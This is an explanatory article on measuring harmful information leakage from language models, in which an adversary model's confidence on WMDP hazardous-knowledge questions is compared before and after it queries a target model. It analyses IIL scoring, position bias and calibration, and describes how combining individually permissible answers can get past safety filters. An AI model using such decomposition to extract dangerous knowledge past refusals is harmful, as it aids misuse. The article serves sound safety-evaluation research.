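# Measuring information leakage from language models through confidence gains on knowledge benchmarks

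## What is measured, and why with multiple-choice questions

Information leakage from a language model is the harmful knowledge that a user can gain from the model's answers, whether or not any single answer is harmful. A language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece by probabilities learned from a large body of writing. Chat assistants are language models trained further, in part to refuse dangerous requests. To measure leakage, researchers use a second language model, the adversary model, in place of a malicious user. The adversary model answers multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, consults the model under test, called the target model (or "victim" in some papers), and then answers the same questions again. If its confidence in the correct answers has risen, it has probably gained useful information from the target model.

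Most safety tests send the target model a dangerous request and judge whether the reply is harmful. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a forbidden reply. This rate misses forbidden information that can be worked out from permitted replies. For example, a teacher who refuses to tell a pupil the answer to question 7 but explains two definitions and a formula may have given the answer away, even though nothing the teacher said broke the rule.

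Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) formalize this point in *LLM Censorship* by treating a safety filter as a function on strings of text. The provider chooses a set P of permissible strings. The filter passes a string unchanged if it belongs to P and otherwise replaces it with a member of P, such as a refusal. They argue that it is hard to tell what belongs to P. For computer programs, they rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can tell from a program's text whether its behaviour is of a permitted kind. (They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real machines, which have limited memory.) Their other argument holds even for a perfect filter. Because the filter works on one string at a time, a user who knows how the pieces fit together can combine several permissible strings into one outside P. How much a set of harmless answers reveals therefore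 depends on what the user already knows.

### Two kinds of adversary

Two definitions of success follow from this, and *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2025) bases its evaluation on the difference between them.

A *security adversary* tries to get a forbidden output from the target model. Each prompt q has a set T of impermissible outputs, and the adversary scores 1 if the model's output is in T and 0 otherwise. The model is secure only if the score is 0 for every prompt and every output. The familiar example is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. Testers check whether the reply opens with a phrase of compliance, or whether another model, acting as judge, rates it above some threshold.

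An *inferential adversary* wants the answer to a question. It starts with some belief about the answer, reads the target model's replies, and succeeds to the extent that its belief in the harmful answer grows. It can succeed even if none of the replies is forbidden. Its success is measured over all the replies together, whereas a judge of single outputs would have to pass or fail each one.

A target model can therefore leak information even if it is perfectly secure. It can also fail the security test without leaking anything, if the forbidden text it produces is wrong or contains only what the adversary already knew. Glukhov and colleagues mention such cases only briefly, but an attack success rate counts each one as a full success.

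They also point out that research on data privacy has faced a similar problem. Early attempts to protect people in a dataset removed names and other identifiers, but failed because anyone could combine the remaining data with outside information to identify people. Differential privacy, which came later, limits how much releasing data can add to any one person's risk. The proposal for language models borrows this idea by measuring what the answers add, regardless of how each one looks on its own.

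### Before and after

The measurement has four steps.

1. The adversary model receives a question with its answer options and nothing else. The evaluator records the probability that it gives the correct answer. This is the prior confidence, p0.
2. The adversary model asks the target model a few questions and reads the answers. What it keeps from the exchange is the transcript.
3. The evaluator puts the original question to the adversary model again, now together with the transcript, and records the probability of the correct answer a second time. This is the posterior confidence, p1.
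4. A formula turns p0 and p1 into a leakage score for that question, and the evaluator averages the scores over many questions.

Because of step 1, the score counts only what the target model adds. If the adversary model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 both before and after the exchange, the score is zero, even if the transcript looks alarming. This is sensible if the goal is to measure the harm from making the target model available, since a user who already knows the answer gains nothing from hearing it again.

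The score depends on the adversary model's existing knowledge as well as on the target model. Glukhov and colleagues tried three small adversary models and found large differences in how much each gained. They add that the three are difficult to compare because each starts from different probabilities.

A worse problem is that p0 may understate the information the adversary model already has. The evidence comes from an earlier version of the same work. *A False Sense of Safety* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, July 2024) first set out the two kinds of adversary and tested the idea without multiple-choice questions. It used 30 questions about illegal activities from each of three public datasets. Annotators from the research team sorted the adversary model's final answers into empty, refused, irrelevant and affirmative, meaning that the answer gave relevant information. The adversary model was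 Mistral 7B, a small open model, and the target model was Meta's much larger Llama 2 70B. The numbers of affirmative answers out of 30 were as follows.

| Dataset | Adversary model alone | After consulting Llama 2 | After consulting a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden Questions | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Harmful Behaviours | 19 | 23 | 27 |
| DangerousQA | 8 | 27 | 26 |

The adversary model did about as well, and on one dataset better, when it consulted only its own copy (last column), so the results in the middle columns can't simply be read as leakage. Glukhov and colleagues rightly concluded that the adversary model had knowledge that a direct question did not bring out, and that this makes it hard to separate the target model's contribution from the adversary's own strength. Samples of 30 are small and the labels are coarse, but the pattern is clear enough that every before-and-after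 score needs a control condition, a run in which the adversary model gets something other than the target model's answers.

The preprint also shows why the measurement moved to multiple-choice questions. An affirmative answer may not be correct, and the preprint acknowledges that annotators from its own team might be biased. A deeper problem is that the gain of an inferential adversary is a sum over all harmful answers, which for an open question means every string of text that would count as one. Nobody can list those strings, let alone compute the probability that the adversary model assigns to each. A multiple-choice question has four possible answers, one of them correct. The adversary's belief is then four probabilities that add up to one, and no judge has to decide whether an answer is good enough.

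The October 2024 revision of the preprint made measured leakage the basis of a new evaluation framework. The 2025 version, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, applies the framework to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics.

The multiple-choice options give the adversary model a hint, since a real user does not start with four candidates that are sure to include the right answer. When p1 is high, the model can pick out the right answer, which is a weaker ability than producing it.

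### The WMDP questions

The questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a fixed set of test items on which researchers compare models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, made the benchmark with the data company Scale AI, according to the Center's newsletter issue *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how a consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000.

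WMDP has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. In a plain average over all questions, cybersecurity therefore has more than half of the weight and chemistry about a ninth. The benchmark was larger at first, with 4,157 questions according to the Center for AI Safety's launch post, *The WMDP Benchmark*.

The builders wanted to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model holds and to test methods of unlearning, which try to remove a body of knowledge from a model after training while leaving the rest intact. For both purposes, they wanted a test that any research group could run automatically, at a time when developers kept most of their own evaluations private. They therefore used multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one key (the option that counts as correct). A program can mark the answers, and a model that guesses at random will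 get about 25 per cent.

A public test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge close to it instead. They started from threat models, which describe the stages of a malicious project, and wrote questions about what someone would need to know at those stages. The questions relate to the hazardous knowledge in one of three ways. Some concern a *precursor*, a field that a person would have to master before reaching the dangerous one. Others concern a *neighbour*, which is material near the boundary between the harmless and highly sensitive parts of a topic. The rest concern a *component*, one of several parts that a dangerous whole requires, and for these they preferred parts whose main use is offensive.

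At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Experts could also flag a question as sensitive, and the builders removed every flagged question. Two further experts reviewed every question in biology and chemistry, which raised the most concern, only for sensitivity. The builders removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Lawyers then checked the set for compliance with American export controls.

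The published WMDP questions include only those that experts judged safe to print, yet the leakage measurement treats knowledge of the correct option as impermissible. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption, and they soften it by using only the questions that automatic safety filters flag as dangerous. Li and colleagues caution that a model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one that does well may still be unable to put the knowledge together in the right order. Inferences from low scores are therefore much safer than inferences from high ones, which is a difficulty for a method that looks for rises in confidence.

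### Confidence, logarithms and entropy

A harmless question illustrates the arithmetic. Which city is the capital of Australia: Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne or Perth? The correct answer is Canberra. The table gives invented probabilities for an adversary model before it consults the target model, after a helpful exchange, and after a misleading one.

| | Before | After a helpful exchange | After a misleading exchange |
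|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Melbourne | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Perth | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Log gain, in nats | – | 1.39 | −0.69 |
| Entropy, in nats | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

*Confidence* here means the probability a model assigns to an option. It does not refer to feelings or to whether the model would claim to be sure. In the helpful case, the confidences are p0 = 0.20 and p1 = 0.80.

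The *log gain* is log(p1/p0), where log is the natural *logarithm*. The natural logarithm of a number is the power to which e, about 2.718, must be raised to get that number. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so doubling a confidence always adds log 2, or 0.69, to its logarithm, whether the confidence goes from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8. In the helpful case the confidence grows fourfold, so the log gain is log 4, or 1.39 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. The same gain is exactly 2 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the misleading case the confidence in Canberra halves, so the log gain is negative.

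*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the sum of p × log(1/p) over every probability p in the set. The sum is zero when one option has all the probability, and with four options it is highest, at log 4, when each has a quarter. Glukhov and colleagues explain entropy in their preprint with the game Twenty Questions. If one player picks a number from 1 to 100, the other begins with an entropy of log 100, or 4.61 nats. Asking whether the number is at most 50 removes 0.69 nats whatever the reply. Asking whether it is at most 10 gets a "no" nine times out of ten and removes only 0.33 nats on average.

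Entropy alone cannot serve as a leakage score. It falls from 1.22 to 0.71 in both right-hand columns, although one exchange made the adversary model confident in the correct answer and the other made it confident in a wrong one. Distinguishing the two cases requires an answer key, which is another reason to use questions that have one.

Entropy is still useful for choosing the questions. Glukhov and colleagues kept only those on which the adversary model's entropy before the exchange was above 0.25. By their calculation, this means the model gave no option a probability above about 0.97. They do not state the unit, but 0.97 is consistent with bits; in nats the limit would be nearer 0.95. The rule removes questions on which the adversary model was already nearly certain. They report that its first guess on these was more often right, so there was little left to gain. But the rule also removes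 questions on which the model was confidently wrong, where the log gain can be very large. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.80, the gain is 4.4 nats, more than three times the gain in the Canberra example.

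## How a model's confidence in an answer is read

Researchers usually read the two confidences, p0 and p1, when the adversary model chooses its next *token*. A token is a piece of text from the model's fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word or a single letter.

The evaluator writes out the question, lists the options under the letters A to D and instructs the model to reply with the letter alone. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible first token of the reply. The evaluator takes the scores of the four letters and converts them into probabilities with *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) uses this method. Glukhov and colleagues also instruct the adversary model to reply with only the letter and take the next-token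 probabilities of the options.

Here is the calculation for the capital of Australia, with invented scores.

| Option | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Canberra | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 |
| B. Sydney | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| C. Melbourne | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| D. Perth | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of 103, 102, 101 and 100 would give the same last column. That column therefore doesn't show how the letters compare with the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the word "The" has a score of 5 and every token other than "The" and the four letters has a negligible probability. Then the model will begin its reply with "The" 83 per cent of the time, and the four letters will share the other 17 per cent. The model's confidence in Canberra, option "A", is 0.11 when measured over the whole vocabulary and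 0.64 when measured over the four letters alone.

### Raw and renormalised confidence

The first figure, 0.11, is the raw probability that the reply begins with "A". The second is the probability of "A" given that the reply begins with one of the four letters. *Renormalising* converts the first to the second by dividing it by the total probability of the four letters. A leakage score has to use the second, because the first depends both on whether the model knows the answer and on whether it follows the answer format.

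Because raw confidence depends on both knowledge of the answer and adherence to the answer format, a leakage score based on it can be large even when no information about the answer has leaked. Suppose that before the exchange the adversary model assigns a probability of 0.05 to the correct letter and 0.10 to all four letters combined. After reading the transcript, it follows the format more closely, and these probabilities rise to 0.45 and 0.90. The renormalised confidence is 0.5 both times, so the transcript has added no information about the answer. The raw confidence, however, has grown ninefold, a log gain of 2.20 nats. Glukhov and colleagues' score, impermissible information leakage (IIL), multiplies this gain by p1, the raw confidence after the exchange, which gives 0.45 × 2.20 = 0.99 nats. For comparison, the highest average IIL reported in their October 2024 revision was 0.95.

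They don't say which kind of figure they used, but two details suggest that the problem is smaller than in this example. First, they calculate that an entropy above 0.25 rules out any probability above about 0.97. This calculation assumes four probabilities that add up to one, as renormalised figures do. It is only a weak hint, because the October 2024 revision gives the same 0.97 for a threshold of 0.5, which is wrong in both bits and nats. Second, their instruction to the adversary model allows for the case where no additional information follows, so they probably used the same wording before and after the exchange.

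Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how much the choice between raw and renormalised confidence affects *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model has a confidence of 0.7, it is right about 70 per cent of the time. They used the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. Across five small open models, five benchmarks and five styles of prompt, switching between the two kinds of confidence changed this error by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.2 in about a quarter of the 125 combinations. The largest change was for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a close relative of one of the adversary models in the leakage experiments. On one task, its error was 0.891 with raw confidence and 0.066 with renormalised confidence.

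Renormalising also has a drawback, because it gives a normal-looking result even when the model is about to write something else. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these five numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The renormalised forecasts of three Qwen3 models were no better than chance at separating the questions the reader got right from those it got wrong. A transcript could cause the same failure, since it also contains questions that the adversary model might start to answer.

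Guo and colleagues therefore recommend recording the *option mass*, the total probability on the permitted replies before renormalising. They treat a median below 0.5 as a warning, but it doesn't prove failure. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" had almost no mass, yet their renormalised probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Their main repair is to start the model's reply with a fixed phrase that leads up to the answer. This raised the median mass above 0.5 on all nine models they tested, and the Qwen3 forecasts became better than chance. But their squared error was still slightly worse than that of a constant forecast of 0.5, which matters for leakage because the score uses the actual probabilities and not just their ranking.

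Many vocabularies contain "A" both with and without a space in front, so *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds up the probabilities of these variants before renormalising. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) warns against applying softmax to numbers that are already probabilities, because this flattens them. With four options, it would turn complete certainty into a confidence of 0.48. *STEER-ME* (2025) offers an alternative to renormalising that moves the confidences towards equality when the model gives the options little total probability. This is reasonable for grading a model that ignores instructions, but in a leakage test it would count better formatting as a gain in confidence.

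### Preferences for letters and positions

A model's preference for certain answer letters still skews the renormalised figures. Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models favour options in certain positions, and identified the letters themselves as a main cause. *GYROval* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about the direction, with some finding a bias towards "A" and others towards later options.

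In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the correct answer's position affects accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with four options per question. They put every correct answer under A, then every one under B, and so on, and compared the accuracies. The gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. It was 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B, which is close in size to the adversary models in the leakage experiments. Adding five worked examples to the prompt increased the smallest model's gap to 56.9 points. The gap was about 5 points or less for all eight models when they had to reason step by step before answering.

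A constant preference for an answer letter doesn't cancel out between the two readings, so the same information from the transcript can produce different log gains. Suppose that without any preference the confidence would rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a log gain of 1.10 nats. If the model favours the correct letter enough to triple its odds, the confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and the log gain is only 0.59 nats. If the model disfavours that letter by the same factor, the confidence rises from 0.10 to 0.50 and the log gain is 1.61 nats.

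The usual remedy is to rotate the options so that each one appears once under each letter, then average the results. With four options this takes four runs, compared with 24 for every possible order. The result depends on whether the evaluator averages the confidences or the log gains. For the two biased cases above, averaging the confidences gives 0.30 before and 0.70 after, a log gain of 0.85, while averaging the two log gains gives 1.10. A method that needs less compute, which *SCOPE* (2025) attributes to Zheng and colleagues, estimates the preference for each letter from 5 per cent of the data and removes it from the rest.

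Averaging over option orders makes the answers more stable, though not always more correct. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a finding that averaging each order with its reverse stabilizes answers partly because the model settles on the same wrong option both times. Glukhov and colleagues mention no reordering, so their scores probably include some bias from the order of the options. Part of it should average out over a few hundred questions if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters.

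### The written answer, and calibration after training

The first token can also disagree with the answer the model goes on to write, as it often did in early chat models. *My Answer is C* (2024) found a mismatch more than 60 per cent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the same model scored 34.9 per cent on MMLU by its first token and 43.1 per cent by its written answer. For Mistral's 7B model the two scores were almost equal, at 53.2 and 53.6. More recent evidence suggests that the problem can disappear with a plain prompt. Guo and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on 240 reading passages, and the most probable letter matched the written answer whenever the reply contained a readable answer.

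Confidence that agrees with the written answer isn't necessarily well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model was well calibrated before it was trained on human feedback and clearly less so afterwards. A common explanation is that training to predict text penalises inaccurate probabilities, whereas training on human preferences rewards the preferred reply without penalising excess confidence.

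Calibration after such training varies widely between models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options, Karmakar and Chatterjee more recently found calibration errors from 0.085 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.497 for Gemma-3-4B. They compared only instruction-trained models here, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the error comes from the training. The main danger for measuring leakage is that an adversary model becomes overconfident after reading the transcript, because IIL gives more weight to a high p1.

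One correction is to divide all the scores by a constant, called the *temperature*, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, Canberra's 0.64 in the first table falls to 0.46, and the ranking of the options stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues found that this kind of adjustment largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human feedback. An evaluator could choose the temperature using harmless questions of similar difficulty. The right temperature may differ between a short prompt and one that contains a transcript, so the evaluator should check it on both.

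### Models that reason first, and models that hide their probabilities

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their first token is usually a word like "Let" or "First" and can't be read as the answer. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason first but still graded the first character, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 71–90 per cent to 10–20 per cent. They recovered the loss by adding "Final answer:" after the reasoning and reading the letter that followed.

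This repair gives the right letter but a misleading confidence. Once the reasoning has concluded that the answer is B, the probability of B will be near 1 even if the conclusion was in doubt. The uncertainty is in which conclusion the reasoning reaches, which can differ between runs. To measure it, the evaluator has to run the model many times and average the final probabilities.

If the model is run only once before the exchange and once after, noise can look like leakage. Suppose the transcript adds no information, so the model reaches the correct answer in 70 per cent of runs both before and after the exchange, and its final confidence in that answer is always 0.999 or 0.001. In 21 per cent of cases the first run will be wrong and the second right, which gives an IIL of 6.9 nats. The reverse is equally likely but gives only −0.007 nats, because the score multiplies the log gain by the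 posterior confidence. The average IIL is then 1.45 nats instead of zero.

Other models don't make their probabilities available. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) point out in *Confidence Elicitation* that a closed model may provide only its text. The score needs probabilities only from the adversary model, so the target model can be closed. This becomes a problem when an evaluator wants to use a closed model as the adversary, for example to represent a more capable user.

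Some services return the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses such a list and fills in any missing option with a share of the leftover probability. This is risky for a leakage score because p0 is a guess if the correct letter is missing from the list before the exchange. Guessing 0.001 instead of 0.00001 lowers the log gain by 4.6 nats.

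Repeated sampling needs only the model's text output. The evaluator asks the question many times with random sampling switched on and counts how often the model chooses the correct option. For a model that answers at once, this share approaches the renormalised next-token probability as the number of runs grows. For a model that reasons first, the share also reflects variation in the reasoning between runs. The method estimates small probabilities poorly. An option with a true confidence of 0.05 has a 36 per cent chance of never appearing in 20 runs, and a p0 of zero makes the log gain infinite. Adding one to each option's count avoids this, but the estimate then depends on the number of runs. With four options, one that is never chosen gets 0.042 after 20 runs and 0.0096 after 100, a difference of about 1.5 nats in the log gain.

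*Stated confidence* is even easier to collect, because the evaluator just asks the model for a number. But a leakage score requires the probability of the correct option even when the model picks another one, so the usual question of how sure the model is of its own answer isn't enough. The evaluator would have to ask for a probability for each of the four options, and these may not add up to one.

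The evidence on whether a model's stated confidence is reliable is mixed. Formento and colleagues report that it was calibrated for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. But Karmakar and Chatterjee found that on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token confidence on the same questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, token confidence | Calibration error, stated confidence |
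|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. On easier benchmarks, Karmakar and Chatterjee found little consistent difference between stated and token confidence. A leakage test uses questions that the adversary model finds hard, so the results on MMLU-Pro are probably the better guide. Stated confidence was also hard to collect with one style of prompt, for which Mistral-7B gave a readable number in fewer than 5 per cent of replies on three of the five benchmarks.

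When an evaluator can choose the adversary model, the best option is an open model that answers without reasoning first and provides its token probabilities. Repeated sampling is a reasonable substitute when the model reasons first or doesn't provide its probabilities, as long as the number of runs is large and the same for the before and after measurements. Stated confidence from small models is too unreliable for a score that depends on ratios.

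### Whether this is a belief

Glukhov and colleagues call the adversary model's probability for an answer its belief in that answer. This use of the word is defensible. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a degree of belief is a disposition to act, shown by the bets a person would accept. A next-token probability is also a disposition, since it determines how often the model will give each answer. It changes with new evidence in the prompt and, in a well-calibrated model, matches how often the answer is right.

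The argument against treating a model's measured confidence as a belief is that a belief about Australia's capital shouldn't depend on whether Canberra is option A or option D. The confidence also shouldn't be 25 to 60 points higher when the model states it than when the evaluator reads it from the token probabilities. If the two readings differ this much, it is unclear which would be the belief.

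A model's probabilities should also be consistent with each other. For example, removing Perth from the list of options should not change the odds between Canberra and Sydney. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports a related test on three "decision models", which assign a probability to each option in a list. Each list had several correct options. The test removed the most probable option and compared the new probability of the second most probable with what it would be if the odds among the remaining options stayed the same. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the average probabilities differed from that figure by 0.01 to 0.13. The models were therefore fairly consistent on average, though single lists could differ by more.

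Whether the reading is called a "confidence" makes little difference to a before-and-after comparison, as long as both readings use the same method and the result holds when the options are reordered. The theory behind the score is stricter, because the proofs of Glukhov and colleagues treat the prior and posterior confidences as parts of a single probability distribution. The confidence after reading, averaged over all the transcripts the adversary might expect, must therefore equal the confidence before. A model that gives the letter A a higher probability after every long transcript, whatever its content, breaks this rule.

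## Formulas that turn two confidences into a leakage score

The same two confidences, p0 and p1, can make a target model appear to leak under one formula but not under another. There are four obvious candidate formulas.

- The *change in accuracy* depends only on which option the adversary model favours. It is +1 if the favourite was wrong before the exchange and right afterwards, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise.
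- The *difference* is p1 − p0.
- The *log gain* is log(p1/p0).
- *IIL* is p1 × log(p1/p0).

The table applies all four formulas to seven pairs of confidences. The calculation for the pair 0.48 and 0.52 assumes that a single wrong option holds all the remaining probability.

| p0 → p1 | Change in accuracy | Difference | Log gain, in nats | IIL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 → 0.90 | +1 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
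| 0.001 → 0.009 | 0 | 0.008 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 → 0.985 | +1 | 0.885 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| 0.55 → 0.95 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.48 → 0.52 | +1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 → 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.69 | −0.07 |
| 0.20 → 0.001 | 0 | −0.199 | −5.30 | −0.01 |

Glukhov and colleagues reject the change in accuracy as too coarse. A rise in confidence in the right answer from 0.55 to 0.95 leaves accuracy unchanged, while a rise from 0.48 to 0.52 counts as a complete success. Alongside their main score, they report a success rate, which is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after the exchange. This rate ignores answers that go from right to wrong, so an adversary model that guesses at random both times would have a success rate of 25 per cent without learning anything.

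The difference p1 − p0 is easy to understand, but it is the same for a rise from 0.10 to 0.30 as for a rise from 0.75 to 0.95. The log gain is 1.10 nats for the first rise, which triples the confidence, and 0.24 nats for the second. Glukhov and colleagues derive the log gain from *cross-entropy*, the usual measure of error for a model that predicts probabilities. For a question with one correct answer, the cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the confidence in that answer. The log gain is how much the exchange reduces this cross-entropy.

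The first two rows of the table illustrate their objection to the log gain. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold increases, so each has a log gain of 2.20 nats. But someone who ends at 0.9 practically has the answer, while someone who ends at 0.009 still thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying the log gain by p1 separates the two cases, giving an IIL of 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

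The pair 0.10 and 0.985 comes from a question whose results they publish in detail. The adversary model began with a confidence of 0.84 in a wrong option, so the exchange changed its answer. Another way of questioning the target model on the same question raised the adversary's confidence in the correct option to 0.80. The log gains of the two runs are 2.29 and 2.08, while the IILs are 2.25 and 1.66, so the weighting increases the gap from 0.21 to 0.59.

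### The range of IIL

For a fixed p0, the largest possible IIL is −log p0, which the adversary model reaches when it becomes certain of the correct answer. The smallest is −p0/e, which occurs when p1 = p0/e, or about 37 per cent of p0. At that point the slope of p1 × log(p1/p0) with respect to p1, which is log(p1/p0) + 1, is zero.

| p0 | Highest IIL | Lowest IIL | p1 at the lowest IIL |
|---|---|---|---|
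| 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

When the starting confidence p0 is 0.25, the highest possible score is about 15 times as far from zero as the lowest. One question on which the adversary model learns the answer therefore outweighs 15 on which the target model misleads it. The imbalance reverses only when p0 is above about 0.76, where the adversary model has little left to learn.

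IIL also rises back towards zero when the adversary model is so badly misled that p1 falls below p0/e. If the target model reduces the adversary model's confidence in the correct answer to zero, the IIL is zero, the same as if the exchange had changed nothing, whereas the log gain would be minus infinity.

The upper limit is one reason adversary models are hard to compare. If two models both become certain of the right answer to a question, one that started at a confidence of 0.10 gains 2.30 nats, while one that started at 0.50 gains only 0.69. An average IIL therefore depends partly on the adversary model's initial confidence in the right answers.

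### Noise produces a positive average

IIL counts gains more than losses, so random changes in confidence give a positive average. Suppose an adversary model has a confidence of 0.25 in the correct answer to every question. After the exchange, its confidence is 0.45 on half of the questions and 0.05 on the other half. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.) The four scores, averaged over the questions, give conflicting results.

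| | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.25 → 0.05 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Log gain | 0.59 | −1.61 | −0.51 |
| IIL | 0.26 | −0.08 | +0.09 |

The change in accuracy depends on how the wrong options share the rest of the probability, which the example leaves open.

The positive IIL is not evidence of a leak. If the adversary model had gained real information and its confidences were well calibrated, its confidence in the correct answers would have risen on average, but the average stays at 0.25. The rise on one half isn't evidence that the target model leaked something there either, because the adversary model can't identify which half that is.

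The bias is easy to approximate when the changes are small. If p1 varies around p0 with a standard deviation of s, the average IIL is about s²/(2p0), and the average log gain is about −s²/(2p0²). With p0 = 0.25 and s = 0.1, these are +0.02 and −0.08. When the average IIL is positive and the average log gain is negative, noise or misinformation is a likely explanation, and the evaluator should check for these before reporting a leak.

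Noise in p0 also matters. If both readings vary in the same way and independently of each other, the average log gain is zero because the errors cancel. But the average IIL equals the covariance of p and log p, which is positive because log p rises with p. If each reading is 0.45 or 0.05 with equal chances, the average IIL is 0.22 nats, more than twice the figure for noise in p1 alone. The 1.45 nats in the earlier example of a model that reasons before answering is an extreme case of the same effect.

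Adding more questions shrinks the margin of error but not the bias, so a large enough test will show a statistically significant IIL even in pure noise. An evaluator can reduce the noise by averaging several readings of each confidence before applying the formula, or can compare the result with an equally noisy control condition.

### Rewards for overconfidence

Suppose the adversary model starts with 0.25 on each of the four options, and the transcript rules out two of them without favouring either of the others. The model should then put 0.5 on each remaining option, and the IIL is 0.5 × log 2, or 0.35 nats, whichever of the two is correct. If the model instead puts all its confidence on one of them, the IIL is equally likely to be 1.39 nats, if that option is correct, or zero, if it is not. The expected IIL is then 0.69 nats, twice as much for the same information.

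A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is highest when a forecaster reports its true probabilities. IIL is not proper. Its formula curves upwards in every confidence, so the highest expected score always comes from reporting a confidence of 1 in a single option, even when the forecaster is uncertain. That option need not be the most probable one. If an option's true probability is q, reporting a confidence of 1 in it has an expected IIL of q × log(1/p0), which favours options that started low. In the Canberra example, the adversary model starts with 0.20 on Canberra and 0.50 on Sydney. Suppose the transcript should leave it with 0.40 on Canberra and 0.55 on Sydney. Sydney is the more likely answer, but reporting a confidence of 1 in it has an expected IIL of only 0.38, compared with 0.64 for Canberra.

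The log gain passes the test. If the true probabilities of the options are q and the forecaster reports r, the expected log gain is lower than for an honest report by the sum of q × log(q/r) over all options. This sum is the *relative entropy* of q and r, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the highest expected gain. Subtracting log p0 doesn't change this, because the starting confidence is already fixed. In the example with two remaining options, the honest report gains 0.69 nats whichever one is correct, while putting all the probability on one of them scores minus infinity if the other is correct.

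The difference p1 − p0 isn't proper either. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, honest reporting gives an average p1 of 0.52, while assigning probability 1 to the likelier option gives 0.60. Accuracy is only weakly proper. Honest reporting never lowers the expected score, but any other report that favours the same option does equally well.

Honest reporting matters even though the adversary model isn't choosing its confidences to raise its score, because researchers choose adversary models, prompts and training methods. If they choose by IIL, they will tend to select for overconfidence. The problem also affects comparisons in which nobody selects anything. A model that starts with a confidence of 0.25 on each of four options, learns nothing from the exchange, and always ends up completely certain of a randomly picked option is right a quarter of the time. Its average IIL is 0.25 ×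 1.39 = 0.35 nats, exactly the same as that of an honest model that has correctly ruled out two of the four options.

### What can be said for the weighting

Glukhov and colleagues' reason for the weighting is still good. A malicious user is unlikely to act on an answer with a probability of 0.009, and a safety metric should reflect that.

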